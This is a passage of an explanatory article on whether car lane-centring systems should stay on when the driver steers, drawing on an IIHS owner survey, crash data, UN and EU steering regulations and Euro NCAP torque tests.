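Mueller and one of her co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Between August 2023 and March 2024, they surveyed online about 315 owners of each of the four makes, all of whom used their car's lane centring at least sometimes.

The owners watched videos filmed from a car of their own make with the system on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup towing a trailer close to the line between the lanes. In the third, the trailer swerved in and out of its lane before the car passed it. After each video, the owners were asked what they would do with the wheel.

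| Owners who said they would... | Nissan (stays on) | Ford (stays on) | Tesla (switches off) | GM (switches off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to one side: clear road | 22% | 22% | 11% | 16% |
| Steer to one side: trailer on the line | 37% | 39% | 27% | 33% |
| Steer to one side: swerving trailer | 41% | 44% | 33% | 33% |
| Have no hands on the wheel: clear road | 4% | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| Have no hands on the wheel: trailer on the line | 4% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
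| Have no hands on the wheel: swerving trailer | 3% | 7% | 9% | 11% |

Mueller and colleagues adjusted the answers about steering for what people said they would do without the system. After this adjustment, owners of cooperative systems were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side on the clear road (95% confidence interval 3% to 77%), 26% more likely with the trailer on the line (8% to 45%) and 29% more likely with the swerving trailer (12% to 46%).

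After adjustment for how often people normally drove hands-free, owners of cooperative systems were 40% (9% to 61%) less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel with the trailer on the line, and 48% (22% to 67%) less likely with the swerving trailer. There was no real difference on the clear road.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes the 40% and 48% figures as "sizable differences". The absolute gaps are about four or five percentage points, because few owners of any make planned to have no hands on the wheel. Nissan owners account for much of the gap. Ford and Tesla owners differed by only one or two points in those two situations, although Ford's system was cooperative and Tesla's was not.

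The owners stated these intentions while watching a video, and they may act differently in traffic. They had also chosen their cars. On the clear road, 27% of Ford owners and 29% of Nissan owners said they would steer to one side even with the system off, compared with 16% of Tesla owners and 19% of GM owners. That difference can't come from the lane centring. The statistical adjustment accounts for this habit, but owners may differ in other habits that nobody measured.

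There were also only four makes, and they differ in many ways besides steering. If their owners varied for reasons unrelated to cooperative steering, the two cooperative makes would have the two lowest figures by chance one time in six.

Most owners of every make believed that their lane centring stayed on while they steered. Tesla and GM owners were wrong, despite having used their systems for an average of 21 and 14 months respectively. The survey gives little support to designers who argue that switching lane centring off when the driver steers avoids confusion over who is steering. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers intuitively expect cooperative steering and that it influences them without their noticing. The second conclusion is harder to accept on this evidence, because differences between the owners could produce the same pattern. A stronger test would lend people identical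 cars, randomly set lane centring to stay on during steering in half of them, and record how the drivers hold the wheel.

### Trust, annoyance and hands off the wheel

The complaints about fighting the wheel come from a minority of regular users. In each group, between 85% and 91% of owners liked their system's steering assistance. But Mueller and colleagues excluded 179 people who rarely or never drove with their system on, and they probably include the most annoyed owners. The paper also cites earlier research in which drivers accepted lane systems more readily when the corrections were smooth and gentle.

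Only 13% to 18% of owners preferred to be involved in steering, while 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle it. Even with the trailer swerving ahead, at least 79% of each group said they would be comfortable with the system steering.

An earlier survey seems to show the opposite. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports that drivers appeared to prefer features that require them to stay engaged. That survey asked about consumer interest in the technology, while Mueller surveyed regular users. People may become less keen on steering once they have a car that does it for them, or people who dislike steering may be more likely to buy such cars.

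Observations of actual driving suggest that drivers' habits change. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study of people who drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Once they were used to the lane centring, they were over 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as in manual driving. The same system increased drivers' workload in a study De Winter cites, so a system can be tiring and still encourage people to let go.

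In Mueller's survey, 66% of Nissan owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel at least sometimes, although their system requires hands on. Among Ford owners, the figure was 77%. Drivers can't feel the automation steer when they aren't touching the wheel, so at those times they get none of the benefits that advocates expect from shared control.

Mueller and colleagues note that most current systems allow the driver to steer but do not encourage it. They suggest lane centring that requires the driver to take part in steering regularly, but acknowledge this would be hard to design for long straight roads, where little steering is needed.

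### What crash data can show

Nobody has established that partial automation as a whole prevents crashes, let alone that cars with cooperative steering crash less. *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) quotes a statement by the IIHS's president, David Harkey, on partial automation: "There is little evidence it makes driving safer."

The effect of lane centring on crashes is hard to isolate, partly because cars that have it usually have other safety systems too. Mueller and colleagues point out that automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention act on the same types of motorway crash as partial automation. An insurer that finds fewer claims for a well-equipped model can't tell which of these systems caused the difference, and insurance records do not normally show whether lane centring was on at the time.

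Individual crashes have had more influence than statistics. American investigators examined fatal Tesla crashes that occurred with partial automation in use in Williston, Florida (2016), Mountain View, California (2018), and Delray Beach, Florida (2019). Autopilot's steering was not cooperative, but it would be wrong to blame the crashes on that, because cooperative steering makes a difference only when the driver steers. A crash in which the driver never touches the wheel is mainly evidence about the driver's attention.

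Official reporting rules don't solve the problem either. The UN rules for Level 2 systems require makers to monitor their systems in use. They define a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that happens while the system is in "on" mode and either injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off an airbag or similar device. "On" mode includes stand-by, when the system isn't steering. But if a driver's last-second swerve turned the system off completely, the crash would fall outside the definition, while the same crash in a car with cooperative steering would count. To make the two designs comparable, makers would need to report data from the few seconds before each crash.

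A fair comparison would need data on many crashes, but it is feasible. Suppose cars with one design have a serious crash once every million kilometres with lane centring on, and the other design reduces this rate by 20%. Researchers would need about 350 million kilometres of driving with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If each car covers 10,000 km a year with lane centring on, that is 35,000 cars of each kind for a year. Large carmakers sell far more than that, so the main obstacle is the lack of suitable records.

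Even with good records, it is hard to compare different cars because the people who buy them drive differently. A software update that made lane centring stay on in cars already on the road would let researchers compare the same drivers before and after, though they would have to plan the study carefully. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a three-year study during which two updates improved the lane centring and the attention reminders. The researchers compared three separate groups of drivers, and after the second group they began to recruit only people who drove a great deal, so a difference between the last two groups could come from the update or from the drivers.

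### How hard the wheel may push

Many countries apply vehicle regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The United States does not, and Mueller and colleagues describe partial automation as an unregulated technology.

The 2019 version of UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, requires that a driver be able to override any steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action (UNECE, 2019). Overriding a lane-keeping correction or an emergency swerve must take no more than 50 newtons of force on the wheel, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.

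A system can stay within the legal limit of 50 newtons and still be too strong for a surprised driver. On a wheel 38 cm across, that force is a torque of 9.5 N·m, about 19 times what a driver needed to hold the stiffest wheel in Zwaan's simulator 20° from the automation's target. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' emergency experiment, drivers said they couldn't overpower the stiff motor in time, yet it would reach the limit only when the wheel was about 30° from its target.

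The same regulation does not allow a car to disconnect the steering wheel during an emergency swerve, although that design prevented most crashes in the emergency experiments. The swerve also must not cross a lane marking, or move the car more than 0.75 metres sideways where there is no marking. When Hesse and colleagues triggered false swerves with the wheel disconnected, their cars moved 1.82 metres sideways on average. The regulators have in effect accepted that drivers will sometimes interfere with a correct swerve, in return for some protection against a false one.

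Blended commands are easier to reconcile with the rules. Regulation 79 normally requires a continuous relationship between the angles of the steering wheel and the road wheels, but it exempts systems with automatic or corrective steering.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems that do more than Regulation 79 allows. The driver must again be able to override the system's steering with no more than 50 newtons of force. The system "may remain in 'active' mode" as long as the driver's input has priority, and it may let the driver make small corrections, such as avoiding a pothole. Manufacturers can therefore choose either cooperative steering or a system that switches off when the driver steers.

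Regulation 171 also deals with abrupt takeovers. When the system detects a fault, it must withdraw its help gradually if that is safe, and when it reaches its limits as the car starts to cross a lane line, it must avoid a sudden loss of steering support. Limits that the system can't detect are harder to regulate. Makers must list them and justify why the system is still safe. They must also keep the system's actions controllable given the driver's reaction time, for instance by limiting how sharply it can steer. Such a limit gives the driver longer to respond under both shared and traded control.

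### Emergency lane keeping in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires an emergency lane-keeping system in passenger cars and light vans. The technical rules for these systems, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), have applied since July 2022. UNECE has since turned those rules into its own regulation, which came into force on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

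The system has to warn the driver when the car leaves its lane, and at solid lines it also has to steer the car back. Between 70 and 130 km/h, it must stop a slow drift before the car is more than 30 cm over the line. This requirement applies on straight, flat, dry roads with markings in good condition, so a car can pass the test and still do badly on worn markings like those in the motorcycle example.

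At dashed lines, the system has to warn the driver but doesn't have to steer. Drivers may legally cross these lines, and the Commission explains that current technology has trouble telling whether they mean to. Unnecessary corrections might lead drivers to switch the system off. Under this rule, a driver who drifts across a dashed line on a motorway may get only a warning.

The rules make the system slightly inconvenient to switch off. The driver must take at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing and holding a button, and the system comes back on each time she starts the car. If it makes repeated corrections within three minutes while she isn't steering, it must sound a warning from the second correction and a longer one from the third. The warnings should discourage drivers from letting the car drift back and forth between the lane lines, but they could also give an annoyed driver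 another reason to turn the system off.

The 50-newton limit applies here too. Once the driver has overridden the motor, its support must not drop suddenly, which should soften the jolt when the support ends.

Some emergency systems turn the car by braking the wheels on one side instead of acting through the steering wheel. The driver may feel the car change direction but gets no push from a steering motor, so this is closer to blended commands than to haptic shared control.

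### How safety ratings score cooperative steering

Safety ratings reward cooperative steering more directly than the law does. The IIHS assesses partial automation in seven areas, including cooperative steering. Its testers steer from one side of the lane to the other and check whether lane centring stays on. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* covers 14 systems, none of which met all the requirements for monitoring the driver, though Ford's came very close. The rating's core principles are that drivers should keep their eyes on the road and their hands either on the wheel or ready to take it, so a hands-free system can still do well.

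Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, sets out more detailed tests in its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). The car travels at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 metres wide. In the "pothole" test, the steering wheel turns one way and then the other over four seconds, taking the car to about 15 cm from the lane edge. A second test takes it about 50 cm over the line. Testers do each manoeuvre three times with lane centring on and three times with it off, and compare the greatest torque needed.

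These tests account for 25 of the 100 points for driver engagement. Five of the 25 depend on torque. A car gets all five if the manoeuvre takes no more than 2.5 N·m, or if lane centring raises the torque needed by no more than a third. It gets none of the five if the manoeuvre takes more than 2.5 N·m and more than twice the torque needed with lane centring off. For the other 20 points, lane centring has to keep working throughout the pothole manoeuvre and resume by itself after the car has crossed the line or changed lanes. A car gets none of these 20 if overriding lane centring takes 5 N·m or more.

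| Limit | Torque | Force at the rim of a 38 cm wheel |
|---|---|---|
| UN and EU legal maximum | 9.5 N·m | 50 newtons |
| Euro NCAP, for any response points | below 5 N·m | below 26 newtons |
| Euro NCAP, full torque points at any percentage increase | 2.5 N·m | 13 newtons |

A car whose lane centring switches off can still get a good grade for assisted driving. It would lose 20 points for driver engagement but could still score up to 180 out of 200, and the top grade needs 160.

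The larger penalty is in Euro NCAP's main star rating, which many buyers see. To score any driver-monitoring points in that rating, a car that offers assisted driving must get at least half of the 25 points for steering collaboration. A system that switches off can get at most five. Makers that want the driver-monitoring points therefore have a strong reason to choose cooperative steering, even though the law allows either.

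Euro NCAP's tests measure how the car responds to a fixed steering movement. They can show that a system is cooperative and not too stiff, but not that drivers pay more attention with it. Nobody yet has crash data showing that cars that do well in these tests are safer for that reason.

### Hands-free cars and driverless taxis

The ratings encourage drivers to steer, but the rules have begun to allow hands-free driving. The original Regulation 171 required a warning after five seconds without hands on the wheel, or after ten if the driver was watching the road. A car at 110 km/h travels about 300 metres in those ten seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists an amendment, since adopted, that lets systems skip these warnings under some conditions.

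In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed further changes that would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Cars could do this with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on all roads. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, campaigns for road safety and opposes the changes because a driver who looks at the road may still be thinking about something else, yet remains legally responsible for everything the car does. Norway's representative also had reservations, and the working party's report for UNECE records the concern that hands-free driving could bring these systems too close to automated driving. The working party still adopted the draft and sent it for final approval.

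The introduction to Regulation 171 warns of the main danger, that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and may supervise it less closely. It adds that current monitoring can't directly detect a wandering mind.

Rarer takeovers are more dangerous overall only if drivers' attention declines faster than the software improves. In a hypothetical example, a car makes a silent steering error every 10,000 km, and drivers who share control miss one error in 1,000, which leads to one crash every 10 million km. A newer hands-free car makes a tenth as many errors, but its drivers miss one in 100, so it crashes just as often.

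The newer software could also run in a car that keeps the driver's hands on the wheel. If those drivers still missed only one error in 1,000, they would crash once every 100 million km. They might well become less attentive too, because the software seldom fails, but even if they missed one error in 200, they would crash half as often as the hands-free drivers. The example leaves out crashes that drivers cause by interfering when the automation is right, which made up most of the total in De Winter's calculation. This omission matters more as the software improves, because drivers have fewer errors to catch but just as many chances to interfere.

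Hands-free systems weaken the commercial case for shared control more than the safety case. Most of Mueller's owners wanted the car to steer, and carmakers can sell them systems that do. But if drivers let go of the wheel and must still catch failures that come without warning, they face the full difficulty of taking back control. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which drivers responded faster and made smaller corrections when their hands were already on the wheel, and another in which drivers who had been hands-free drifted farther from the centre of the lane as they intervened.

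Driverless taxis, which already carry passengers in several American cities, avoid handovers because nobody is at the wheel. If ordinary cars could drive themselves everywhere, only people who enjoy driving would have much reason to share the steering. Europe is still some way from that. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that EU-wide approval of driverless vehicles has been limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift the cap, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h.
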